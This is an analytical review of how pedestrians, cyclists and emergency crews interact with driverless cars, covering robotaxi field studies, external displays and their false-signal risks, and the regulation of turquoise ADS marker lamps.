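Two more recent studies, summarised by Lee and Domeyer, suggest that many people don't notice the missing driver. In Germany, Harkin and others had a car whose driver was hidden turn at a junction with traffic lights. Pedestrians and cyclists started to cross sooner than with an ordinary car and turned their heads towards it more often, but did not report feeling less safe. Only 18.7 per cent identified the car as automated, so a belief about automation can't easily explain why the rest behaved differently. In the Netherlands, Berge and others tested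 cyclists at a junction without signals. Thirty per cent noticed without prompting that the driver was missing, and 98 per cent noticed when prompted.

Lee and Domeyer report that studies tended to find a change in behaviour when researchers told participants about automated vehicles, and often found none when they didn't. People in a laboratory who know they are meeting a driverless car may therefore react more strongly than people on the street.

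### Around real robotaxis

In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied pedestrians' trust using real cars. For 20 minutes, 33 people repeatedly crossed a 15-metre zebra crossing without traffic lights, in an area where commercial robotaxis operate. The Chinese company Pony.ai also sent a car past repeatedly, with a safety driver who never intervened. Participants trusted automated vehicles more afterwards. Those who admitted to crossing carelessly in everyday life trusted them most, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the cars always responded safely to their mistakes.

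Trust rose most in people who felt comfortable crossing in front of automated vehicles. But participants rated their comfort after the experiment, so the rise in trust could have made them more comfortable. Chang and colleagues filmed the crossings with a drone but analysed only the questionnaires, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who trusted the vehicles more accepted shorter gaps.

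*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, published by Planetizen, reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco, filmed more than a dozen Waymos in one week that failed to stop while he was using a marked crossing. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a person will cross. Some prediction is unavoidable, because a car that stopped for everyone standing near a kerb would make little progress. But when a person has already stepped out at a marked crossing, the car should stop without needing further evidence that they intend to cross.

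Waymos also edge forward. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep towards a crossing before the pedestrian had finished. Waymo says it aims to make its cars assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable. Edging forward may work as a signal while people are still deciding who goes first, but once someone is in front of the car, it is the same movement that made people hesitate in the ghost-driver study.

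Crash figures are much more favourable than these anecdotes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) gives Waymo's estimate that its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). These figures are good reasons to think robotaxis are safe to walk near. They are weak evidence about whether people understand the cars, because crash data exclude near misses such as the one with a toddler on a San Francisco crossing, described in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026).

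There is less evidence on cyclists than on pedestrians. Hulse observed about two dozen cyclists meeting driverless pods on a shared path in London. They were about as likely as pedestrians to move aside, and nearly all kept their speed. Streetsblog USA points out that the insurance study excludes the danger from Waymos parked in cycle lanes. A cyclist passing a parked car can normally judge whether it might pull out by checking for someone in the driver's seat, but this doesn't work with a robotaxi.

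The evidence on traffic officers and emergency crews consists mostly of incidents. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In May, highway patrol officers shouted at a Waymo to stop in the motorway work zone, but there was no driver to hear them. Such cases show that an officer's usual signals can fail, but not how often, because nobody reports the times when a robotaxi responds to them correctly.

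### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies this game to encounters where either a pedestrian or a car must give way.

| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | Collision | Pedestrian goes first |
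| **Pedestrian waits** | Car goes first | Both lose time |

Let p be the chance that the car keeps going, B what the pedestrian gains by not having to wait, and C the cost of being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × B > p × C, or p < B / (B + C)

If someone considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as waiting, they should step out only if the chance of the car failing to stop is below about 1 in 100,000. Human drivers may be drunk, distracted or aggressive, so the pedestrian usually waits, even with the right of way. If people know that an automated car will always stop, the risk is close to zero and stepping out is always the better choice. Millard-Ball predicts that pedestrians will then cross "with impunity" if the car has room to brake, and that automated cars will be slow in dense cities.

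The virtual-reality experiment in *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) supports the prediction. Some cars showed a yellow signal, meaning they had detected the pedestrian and would stop if necessary. People entered the road at once and assumed they had priority. They waited longer when the experimenters added groups of cars with a blue signal, which meant the cars would not stop. But the virtual cars could not injure anyone, so C was zero for every participant.

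Hulse tested the prediction outdoors with real driverless pods in Greenwich in 2018. Of 66 pedestrians who reached a crossing point as a pod approached, 48 per cent crossed in front of it, 41 per cent crossed behind it and 11 per cent waited. In earlier studies of ordinary vehicles, 35 to 40 per cent had waited. About half of those who crossed in front did so when the pod was 10 metres away or less, which gave them about 2.4 seconds.

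Hulse concludes that Millard-Ball's prediction of bolder pedestrians failed, although this behaviour looks bold. Many pedestrians sped up or changed course once they were in the road. When a pod approached people head-on along the path, 95 per cent moved out of its way. In a survey of 267 local people before the trial, respondents expected pedestrians to be no safer around automated vehicles than around ordinary ones.

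Neither interpretation is well established. The pods travelled at only 15 km/h with a steward on board, and people might have stepped out just as readily in front of a slow vehicle with a human driver. Hulse had no human-driven vehicles at the same site for comparison. The trial lasted only weeks, whereas Millard-Ball's prediction concerns people who have learned what the cars will do. Hulse accepts that behaviour could change with experience, and Chang and colleagues found that trust rose, a small sign that it might.

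Some people already exploit the cars' caution. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis*, describes a late-night crowd in San Francisco that cheered as men climbed onto a Waymo and jumped off, while three of the cars stood stalled. In Greenwich, a young man deliberately walked in front of a pod and made it crawl along behind him. Such pranks and harassment are easier to film than a commuter who steps out early to save ten seconds. Crash data would also miss that commuter if the car braked in time. Yielding can also lead to collisions with other vehicles. In six of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind while it was yielding to a pedestrian or a vehicle.

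The prediction also depends on assumptions that don't yet hold. Pedestrians have to recognise an automated car, and The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball himself expects them to be cautious while they can't. A lamp that identifies automated cars could therefore make exploitation easier. The car also has to yield reliably, which the cars in Fowler's videos don't do, and it has to be able to stop in time. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but still hit a child who had hurried out between queueing cars, causing minor injuries. Even if it brakes hard and instantly, a car at that speed needs about 4 metres to stop.

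### Agency without a glance

When a car has no driver, pedestrians lose a small way to influence a vehicle they never agreed to share the street with. In a field experiment that Rothenbücher and colleagues cite, drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. Rothenbücher and colleagues argue that nobody needs to give a robot "the look", because it follows its rules regardless of mood. This is reassuring only if the rules always give pedestrians their right of way. If the software instead predicts whether a person intends to cross, that person still has to show that intention, and the clearest way is to step into the road. This is more dangerous than glancing at a driver from the kerb, because the pedestrian is already in the road if the car fails to respond.

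People may also come to expect more caution from pedestrians. In *Rules versus Risk*, Bardutz et al. (2023) showed people video clips of human-driven cars meeting pedestrians and told them that half of the cars were driving themselves. This label alone led people to write more about the pedestrian's responsibility to be careful. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a similar burden on bystanders, who make room for robots in public places and adapt to their movements. Cities have begun to teach residents how to adapt. In March 2026, the City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) offered advice on sharing the road with cars that have no driver to make eye contact with.

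If pedestrians did start to step out at will, Millard-Ball suggests cities could respond in two ways. They could protect the cars' speed by removing crossings, fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or they could give busy streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge. Fences would restrict pedestrians' freedom much more than the loss of eye contact does, and they would affect everyone who walks, including people who had always waited for a gap.

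## Do external displays help people cross safely?

A driverless car could replace the driver's glance with a signal, such as a light that comes on when the car is about to stop. Engineers call this an external human-machine interface (eHMI), a term that also covers screens, projections and sounds for people outside the vehicle. In virtual reality, people cross sooner and feel safer when a stopping car has an eHMI. There is much less evidence from real roads, and it doesn't show that displays prevent collisions. In one simulator experiment, about a third of people walked out in front of a moving car when its display was wrong.

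### From light strips to eyes

*Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classified 70 eHMI concepts from carmakers, patents and universities along 18 dimensions, such as a concept's form, its message and the number of people it can address. The table shows how many of the 70 concepts used each form, and many used more than one. Most of the drawbacks come from *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of 620 publications.

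| Form | Example | Share of concepts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract light | A strip that pulses when the car gives way | 69% | People have to learn what it means |
| Symbol | A walking figure or a raised hand | 29% | Its meaning can vary between countries |
| Sound | A chime or a spoken message | 29% | Traffic noise can drown it out |
| Text | "STOPPING" or "WALK" | 23% | People have to be able to read the language |
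| Projection | A zebra crossing of light on the road | 17% | UN lighting rules allow only white symbols |
| Human features | Eyes or a smile | 14% | Eyes can address only one person at a time |
| Phone or wearable | A vibration on the wrist | 7% | People without the device get no message |

Researchers still favour lights and screens. Tran and colleagues counted 163 studies of lights and 153 of screens, but only 47 of human features and 37 of projections. Many concepts could not be sold as designed. Only 25 of Dey's 70 concepts clearly complied with existing rules on vehicle lighting, which reserve colours such as red, amber and green for other purposes.

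### Why "walk" is riskier than "I am stopping"

The content of the message probably matters more than its form. A display can show the vehicle's state ("automated system on"), its intention ("I am stopping") or advice to the pedestrian ("walk"). Of the 70 concepts, 56 per cent showed an intention when it was unclear whether the car or a pedestrian would go first, and 29 per cent gave advice. Some also showed that the car had detected someone, which can be dangerous because a pedestrian may take "I see you" to mean "I will stop for you".

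A car that displays "I am stopping" can make the message true by braking. "Walk" implies that the whole crossing is safe, which also depends on other vehicles that the car doesn't control and may not have detected.

Suppose a robotaxi stops in the nearer lane of a two-lane road and shows "WALK". A pedestrian steps out and takes 2.5 seconds to cross that lane. If a car in the farther lane was 35 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h when they stepped out, it arrives just as they enter its lane, and the robotaxi may have hidden it from view. Someone who had read "I am stopping" instead would still have had a reason to check the farther lane.

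Advice can also reach the wrong person. A woman at the kerb and a man ten metres further along can both read "WALK", although the car may have planned to stop only for her.

The case for advice is that people understand it quickly. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, cite several evaluations in which people found "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" relatively clear, and point out that pedestrian traffic lights also give instructions. But a pedestrian light is normally part of a system that stops traffic in every lane, whereas a car can stop only itself. Human factors experts and an international guideline from 2018 therefore favour showing what the vehicle is doing. Even then, designers have to choose the words carefully, because in one study that de Winter and Dodou cite, people couldn't tell whether "GO" meant they should go or the car would.

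### What real vehicles carry

Hardly any of the more expressive designs are used on public roads. According to Tran and colleagues, Waymo added a roof dome of LEDs in 2020 that showed an identifier to help riders find their car. By 2023, the dome could also show yellow and green icons about people crossing or getting in and out, and warn cyclists that a door was about to open. Waymo also added external audio messages for emergency crews and, in 2025, legally required reversing beeps.

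Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented, widely used displays on the robotaxis of the Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai, whose cars communicate mainly through their movement. Drive.ai and the French shuttle maker Navya used the most elaborate displays, with text, symbols and emoji.

The dome helps riders, drivers and cyclists, so it does more than replace a driver's wave at a crossing. Its warning about doors is especially well justified, because a cyclist can't tell from a parked car's movement that a passenger is about to get out.

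### What the experiments found

A 2019 experiment by de Clercq and others, described by de Winter and Dodou, shows the benefit most clearly. Twenty-eight people in virtual reality watched cars approach and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The cars had no display or one of four: a brake light on the front, a smile, the word "WALK" or a moving strip of light. Cars that were going to stop began braking 35 metres away, and their displays changed to the yielding signal at 50, 35 or 20 metres.

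All four displays made people feel safe earlier when the car was stopping, and less safe when it was not. The gain was largest when the signal changed at 50 metres, before the car began to slow. Of the 28 participants, 23 ranked the car without a display last among the five options.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, measured when people stepped out in front of an approaching car. Sixty people each met a virtual car 50 times in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds, where they could walk across a single lane. The car approached at 48 km/h. On most trials in which it stopped, a white band of light around the bodywork pulsed to show that it was giving way. The light came on one second before the car began to brake for half the participants, and one second after for the rest. The researchers excluded seven people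 who repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, which left 53.

People stepped onto the road sooner and rated the situation as less risky when the light was on. Those who got the early light stepped out sooner than those who got the late one (p = 0.003). The published test statistics imply a large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations. The light also raised trust by about 1.1 standard deviations in the early group and 0.7 in the late group.

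These effects are substantial, but participants had few distractions and had learned beforehand what the light meant. Kaleefathullah and colleagues made the light band brighter after some people in pilot tests didn't notice it. A pedestrian on a busy street might well miss it too.

Trials in real traffic suggest that many pedestrians don't notice external displays. In a 2019 trial that de Winter and Dodou describe, pedestrians in a busy urban area often failed to notice a strip of light on the car, although most of those interviewed liked the idea. In an earlier Wizard-of-Oz study, pedestrians looked at the car no more often when it had a display than when it didn't.

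People who meet the same vehicles repeatedly are more positive about external displays. For three and a half months, 102 vehicles at an airport carried a brake light on the front. Most of the 197 staff who answered questions about it had good experiences more often than bad ones. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), the average was 3.35 for good experiences and 1.99 for bad ones. But airport staff work around these vehicles every day and can learn what the signal means, while a visitor to a city would have to guess. In another trial, 30 people met an automated shuttle in mixed traffic. Seventeen considered its external signals necessary, and 16 found that the signals made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

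Recent field experiments are still small. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) tested 20 people in Japan with a real automated vehicle that had a display and either stopped for them or drove past. In Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth's *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, 21 people attended three sessions in a controlled outdoor setting and encountered two different displays. Experiments this small can show whether people step out sooner, but not whether they make a rare, fatal mistake more often.

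The small studies are also hard to combine. Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, but judged it unworkable because different studies used the same name for different measures and many didn't report the size of their effects. Only 10 studies in their collection concerned vehicles in service or tests on the road. Results were mostly clear and favourable in virtual reality but mixed with physical prototypes. There is therefore good evidence that displays speed up decisions in simple scenes, but not that they make streets safer.

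### Does movement already tell people enough?

The strongest argument against displays is that pedestrians already manage without them. Hand signals are rare in ordinary traffic, and people mostly judge a car by its speed, distance and braking. De Winter and Dodou add that pedestrians often can't see a driver's eyes because of darkness, sunglasses or glare on the windscreen. If people cross safely without seeing the driver's eyes, a display has little to replace when there is no driver. A display also competes for attention with everything else on the street.

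De Winter and Dodou give five arguments in favour of external displays. One is that a display can communicate more than a human driver does. An automated car often plans a stop before it begins to slow, and a display can announce this, whereas a driver has no standard signal for it. De Clercq's result at 50 metres supports this. The other arguments are that people want displays, that displays can also show whether the automated system is on or has detected someone, that eye contact sometimes matters, and that a vehicle's movement can mislead.

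Pedestrians' preference for external displays is weak evidence that the displays make crossing safer. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also found that pedestrians preferred vehicles with a display, particularly with visual elements such as text, the car's speed and a pedestrian silhouette. But people comparing a car with a display to one without in an experiment have little reason to choose less information, and they don't have to live with flashing displays on every passing car.

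The evidence on eye contact is more useful because it shows when a display might help. In a 2022 online experiment by Onkhar and others, eye contact from the driver made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. It made no difference while the car was far away, and it didn't make people willing to cross in front of a car that was driving off. A display would probably also be most useful when the car is slowing down or waiting.

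De Winter and Dodou cite a European study of 56 junction crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists as evidence that movement can mislead. In 36 of the crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. Some had wrongly believed that the driver had seen them. A display might have helped those who misread what the vehicle was about to do. But if an automated car fails to detect a person, it would not warn them, and better sensors would be a more direct remedy.

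So far, experiments haven't shown how much a display adds to a car that already brakes well. If a car brakes early and clearly, pedestrians have less uncertainty for a display to remove. Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) studied this in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence* by showing 23 people three braking styles, with and without a text display. A company deciding whether to pay for displays would need the same comparison on real streets, because changing how its cars brake may take only a software update.

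### When the display is wrong

A display is most useful before the car starts to brake, but this is also when pedestrians can't check whether it is right. Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested what happens when the display gives a false signal. On the 37th trial, the display lit up when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept driving at 48 km/h.

Thirty-five per cent of participants walked onto the road. Some were more than a metre into the lane as the car passed, so it hit them in the simulation. These participants had almost never stepped out in front of a moving car when its light was off. Others started to walk and then stepped back. Average trust fell to around 2 out of 10 but largely recovered on the next trials.

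Whether people were used to the early light or the late one made no significant difference to this first mistake. When the light failed again on the 50th trial, nobody in the early group stepped out, but some of the late group still did (p = 0.019). Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. The late group had less time to learn this between the light and the car's arrival.

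The virtual car did nothing to avoid pedestrians. A real car travelling at 48 km/h needs about 15 metres to stop with firm braking, so it would have had about 1.7 seconds after the light came on to detect the pedestrian and start braking. A good emergency braking system would prevent many of these collisions, unless the same fault had caused both the false signal and the failure to stop.

The most likely false signal comes from a car that is working correctly. The car might show that it is stopping for someone 30 metres further down the road, and a nearer pedestrian might think the signal is for them. Suppose a fleet shows its signal to 50,000 people a day and misleads one in 10,000, or five people. If 35 per cent of them stepped out, nearly two people a day would walk in front of a moving car. The 35 per cent comes from young adults in a simulator and the other numbers are invented, but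 the example shows why even rare errors matter.

An earlier study, *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), had 18 people cross in front of a virtual car that showed either a green walking figure or a yellow hand. For nine of them, the display was wrong on the ninth of 12 trials. Either the figure appeared and the car kept going, or the hand appeared and the car stopped.

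None of the nine crossed. Those who saw the hand waited even after the car had stopped, and said the hand was the reason. They relied on the display more than on the car's movement, but the mistake only delayed them. Those who saw a false walking figure stayed on the pavement, so the study doesn't show people walking into danger. But only four or five people saw the walking figure, too few to contradict Kaleefathullah's result. Even if 35 per cent of pedestrians would have stepped out, there would be a 12 to 18 per cent chance that nobody in a group that small did.

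Trust, confidence and perceived safety fell after the error but recovered on the next trial. Holländer and colleagues treat the quick recovery as a basis for overtrust. This is plausible, but a pedestrian who forgives one error in 12 may also be judging the car reasonably by the other 11. It is more worrying that seven of the nine later said the car had behaved as expected.

One remedy is to connect the signal to the brakes, as in a front brake light that comes on only while the car is braking. Such a light can still mislead people about whom the car is stopping for, but unless it malfunctions, it can't come on while the car holds its speed. Pedestrians would lose the early notice that gave de Clercq's participants the most benefit. That loss is acceptable in fast traffic, where a false signal could kill someone, and the late light in Leeds still raised trust. Kaleefathullah and colleagues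 recommend teaching people that a signal may be meant for someone else, but cities can't train every visitor and child, so the design has to be safe for untrained people.

### Several pedestrians, one display

Most of the concepts that Dey and colleagues reviewed broadcast a single message to everyone nearby. Only 9 of the 70 showed unambiguously whether a particular person could safely proceed. Displays that address one person more precisely can usually address fewer people at once. For example, eyes on a vehicle can be directed at only one pedestrian at a time, while a light on the roof can reach a crowd without showing anyone in it who has priority.

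Designers have proposed several ways round this. A car could project a crossing in front of one person, or send a message to their phone or augmented-reality glasses. A projection needs a clear patch of road and suitable light, and a message excludes anyone without the device. Half of the concepts instead add some detail, such as when or where the car will stop or whom it has detected. Marking the stopping point would help the nearer pedestrian in the earlier example by showing that the car would pass them before it stopped.

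### Several vehicles, different displays

Most experiments test one pedestrian with one car, but in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to place 45 people on a four-lane street without traffic lights, where several automated cars approached. The cars had either no display, a display that read "Walk" or "Stop", or one that read "Braking" or "Driving". In some trials, a car in one lane gave way while a car in another did not.

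The signals that misled people came mainly from yielding cars outside the lane they were dealing with. In these mixed situations, "Walk" and "Stop" led to more misjudgements than "Braking" and "Driving", which supports the argument against advice. Messages that describe the vehicle, such as "I am stopping", are therefore safer, but they take more effort to process. Participants looked at them for longer, spread their attention over more cars and had a higher mental load.

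The participants were 20 to 28 years old, and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport. People who knew less about automated cars might have made more mistakes, though they might also have been more cautious. The participants also moved with a hand controller instead of walking.

*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used virtual reality to test, with 32 people, a system in which cars exchange information and show pedestrians one unified message. On a real street, every manufacturer would have to use a compatible system, and ordinary cars would still not be part of it. A message that the crossing is clear would be dangerous unless the automated cars had also detected every ordinary car and cyclist nearby. Wilbrink and Oehl, in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, studied lights on the cars and augmented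 reality, which could give each pedestrian a personal view of several vehicles at once.

A simpler remedy is to standardise a small set of signals. Tran and colleagues propose a basic set that is the same on every vehicle, with optional additions for particular places or groups of people. They compare it to the turn signal, which must follow strict rules on colour and flashing rate but can vary in shape from car to car. Standard signals wouldn't stop two cars from giving different messages, but pedestrians would at least understand both.

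### Blind pedestrians

Lights and screens don't help pedestrians who can't see them. Dey and colleagues judged that only 20 of the 70 concepts could support people with impaired sight or hearing, because the rest used a single kind of signal or didn't combine suitable ones. Researchers have been slow to address this. Tran and colleagues found 11 studies that focused on differences in ability, and the organisers of the field study in Japan considered their study unsuitable for people with impaired vision.

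The obvious remedy is to add a sound, which has to be audible in traffic without annoying people who live nearby. If four cars at a junction all chime, a blind pedestrian also has to work out which chime belongs to which car. A spoken "safe to cross" would be worse than a written "walk", because a blind pedestrian can't check the other lane by looking. A short sound from the car itself that means only "this car has stopped" would be more accurate and easier to locate.

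Traffic lights that beep or vibrate are a precedent for external sounds on cars. Tran and colleagues describe how even major organisations of blind people in the United States disagreed about whether such signals were needed, partly because badly installed ones could increase the risk. The debate gradually moved from whether to have them to where they help most, such as complex junctions. The debate about sounds on cars may follow the same course.

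### Children

Tran and colleagues list 30 studies on age, a category that covers both children and older people, and report that its effects remain underexplored. A young child can't read "STOPPING", and may see a smiling car as friendly without considering whether it will brake. Designers should test symbols and plain lights with children instead of assuming that adults' results apply.

A display can't be a child's main protection, because a seven-year-old who runs after a ball isn't looking at the car. A car that detects a child near the kerb should slow down whatever its display shows. Parents and teachers also need one simple rule to teach children that holds for every make of car, such as waiting until the car has stopped and then checking the other lanes.

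### Cyclists

Researchers have studied cyclists much less than pedestrians. Of the studies that Tran and colleagues collected, 51 include cyclists and 424 include pedestrians. Cyclists feature in 16 of Dey's 70 concepts, none of which was for cyclists alone. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, Brill, Payre and colleagues also call for more research on how displays affect cyclists.

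A pedestrian usually faces the approaching car from the kerb, but a cyclist may be beside it, behind it or crossing its path at 20 km/h, which leaves little time to read a display. A screen on the front grille can't be seen from most of these positions, so researchers have suggested displays visible from all sides. *eHMI for All* (2026) used virtual reality to study how external communication affects cyclists and drivers as well as pedestrians.

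One signal for all road users is easier to learn, but it can't always mean the same thing to each of them. When a car gives way to a pedestrian ahead, a cyclist coming up beside the car needs to know that someone is about to walk out from behind it. A cyclist who takes the car's light to mean "go ahead" could hit the pedestrian.

### Cultural differences

People who can't read the language, including tourists, can't understand text displays. Symbols and colours are more widely understood, but they can still be unclear. People in one study couldn't tell whether a red lamp meant that they should stop or that the car was stopping. Many designers choose turquoise because it has no established meaning in traffic, but some shades can look green.

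Local driving habits also matter. The Chinese robotaxi company WeRide uses a conventional horn to suit local traffic culture, but people elsewhere may hear a horn as an insult. Tran and colleagues found only 10 studies of culture and conclude that its specific effects, like those of age, are largely unknown. Their basic layer of shared signals would suit this problem if researchers test it in several countries before regulators standardize it. Manufacturers could then adapt the additional messages to local languages and customs without changing the signal for stopping.

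### What a trial on real roads would have to measure

A convincing trial would use identical cars on the same streets and switch their displays on and off at random. All the cars would have to brake in the same way, since gentler driving could otherwise explain an improvement. Researchers would film the encounters and mask the display area in the footage, so that those judging pedestrians' behaviour wouldn't know whether the display had been on. Short interviews afterwards would show how many people had noticed the display and what they thought it meant.

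The trial should mainly measure how much time separated each person from the nearest vehicle in any lane, including ordinary cars. Measuring when people step out isn't enough, because stepping out sooner is an improvement only if the crossing is safe. The trial should also count hard braking, people who turn back halfway, and people who wait unnecessarily in front of a stopped car.

Researchers could record every time a car signalled that it was stopping for one person while another was closer, then check what the nearer person did. That would replace the invented figure of one in 10,000 with a measured one. It would also avoid deliberately making a car show a false signal on a public road, which would be unethical.

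The trial would have to be large. If 1 per cent of crossings involved a near miss and the display reduced that to 0.8 per cent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 35,000 crossings with the display on and 35,000 with it off. An experiment with 20 volunteers could not realistically collect that many, but 500 robotaxis that each met 20 crossing pedestrians a day would record 70,000 crossings in a week.

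A week would also be too short because people need time to learn a signal, and then more time to start relying on it. The researchers should therefore compare the first month with the sixth. If near misses fell at first and then rose as people stopped checking whether the car was braking, a short trial would lead them to recommend the wrong design. They would also have to recruit blind people, children with their parents, and cyclists separately, because random filming would capture too few of them.

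## Should a vehicle show that it is driving itself?

An ADS marker lamp shows that the automated driving system is driving. Unlike the displays in the previous section, it doesn't show what the car is about to do, so a pedestrian who sees it still doesn't know whether the car will stop. Smith, in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, recalls that Nevada officials debated such a signal as early as 2011. Most manufacturers and regulators interested in the lamp have since settled on turquoise, but they still disagree about whether cars should carry it.

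### Why turquoise?

Brake lamps are already red, indicators amber and headlamps white, and emergency vehicles flash blue or red. The US road safety agency NHTSA says it chose cyan, a blue-green that other regulators call turquoise, because the obvious colours were taken, according to Infobae's *Carros autónomos podrían ser identificados por el color de su luz* (2026). Mercedes-Benz adds that people notice turquoise easily. It also says physiological and psychological research found the colour ideal for automated driving, Tweakers' *Mercedes-auto's krijgen in VS markeringslichten voor zelfrijdende functie* reports, but the company has an interest in that finding because it wants turquoise to become the world standard.

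The main technical guide is SAE J3134, first issued in 2019. The latest edition, SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), covers how the lamps should perform, where they should go and when they should switch on. It is a recommended practice, so it is not binding unless a regulator adopts it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023), Germany and the carmakers' association OICA showed UN lighting experts a test car in 2023 that followed J3134 and a Chinese draft standard, both of which specified blue-green lamps.

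Designers of external displays also like turquoise, for the same reasons. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), people in a Korean research project rated cyan text messages on vehicles between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5. If one car uses cyan text to tell pedestrians that it is giving way, they could easily think another car's cyan lamp means the same thing. Reserving the colour for the marker lamp would avoid this, but manufacturers could then not use it for anything else.

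### Where cars may carry the lamps

Mercedes-Benz obtained the first American permits for turquoise lamps that show a car is driving itself in December 2023. Electrek (2023) reports that California allowed the lamps on test cars, while Nevada allowed them on production cars, starting with the 2026 EQS saloon. The company put them in the headlamps, tail lamps and door mirrors, and they came on only when Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was active. In March 2025, Germany issued a nationwide test permit that runs until July 2028, according to Interia's *Rewolucja w oświetleniu aut. Nowy kolor oficjalnie dopuszczony przepisami*. BMW has used turquoise on the steering wheel of its Level 3 car, as a signal to the user rather than to other traffic.

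Mercedes-Benz has since dropped Drive Pilot, so the permits have outlasted the feature they were issued for. Its replacement is a Level 2 system, which should never switch the lamps on. Smith has photographed similar lamps on a Chinese robotaxi, so Level 4 fleets may become the main users of such lamps.

### The UN draft and the American proposal

In 2022, the UN's working party on automated vehicles advised against making any extra lamp compulsory worldwide. It still wanted uniform technical rules for countries that choose to require or permit one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV recommendations on AV external signalling* (2022). A task force under GRE, the UN working party on vehicle lighting, has been drafting those rules. GTB, an international group of lighting experts, has supplied much of the text.

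The brightness figures come from a June draft of GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), which made front and rear lamps mandatory. A September version of the same title sets requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps, and tentatively lets countries prohibit their use.

NHTSA published its own proposal on 23 October 2026. The lamps would be optional, but manufacturers that fitted them would have to follow one standard. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Otomobillere yeni aydınlatma rengi* describes the layout and switching, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* gives the brightness limit.

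| | UN drafts, 2026 | US proposal, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Front lamps | 50–300 cd by day, 10–125 cd at night | One or two, no brighter than the parking lamps |
| Rear lamps | 20–120 cd by day, 4–42 cd at night | One or two, no brighter than the parking lamps |
| Side lamps | Still under discussion | One or two on each side |
| Minimum height | 25 cm | About 38 cm |
| Switching | Automatic, with no manual control | Automatic, with all the lamps together |

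A candela (cd) measures how strongly a lamp shines in a given direction, and a candle gives roughly one. Even the brightest front lamp in the UN draft would be weaker than a daytime running lamp, which must give at least 400 cd under UN rules. A turquoise lamp of 50 cd beside it could be hard to pick out in sunshine. The task force has not settled whether a marker lamp may replace the daytime running lamps or the front position lamps. The swap would make a car harder to notice by day. At night, the car would lose some of the white light that shows other drivers which end of it they are looking at.

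Whether to require side lamps is also undecided. GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* (2025) reports that in October 2025 France, Japan and the suppliers' association CLEPA supported making the signal visible from all round the car, for pedestrians as well as police. The task force chair has nevertheless proposed making side lamps optional on all vehicles except medium-sized lorries and small buses. Wide-angle front and rear lamps could make the signal visible from some positions beside the car, but a cyclist alongside the doors might not see it.

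The task force also has to decide whether the rule should include trailers, which hide the rear lamps of the vehicle pulling them. Japan, France and OICA want it to, and the chair's text would allow a lamp on a removable bracket. GlobalAutoRegs' *AV signalling* (2026) lists another question, sent to governments in July, about whether the signal should mean anything on a parked vehicle.

The two sets of rules could conflict over indicators. Japan's vehicle safety laboratory, NTSEL, proposes that a marker lamp combined with an indicator go out on the side that is flashing, which keeps the amber light clear of turquoise, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026). But NHTSA wants all the marker lamps to switch on and off together, so a combined lamp built to the Japanese proposal would apparently fail the American one. The turquoise light would also go out on the side towards which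 the car is turning, where a pedestrian at the corner is most likely to be looking.

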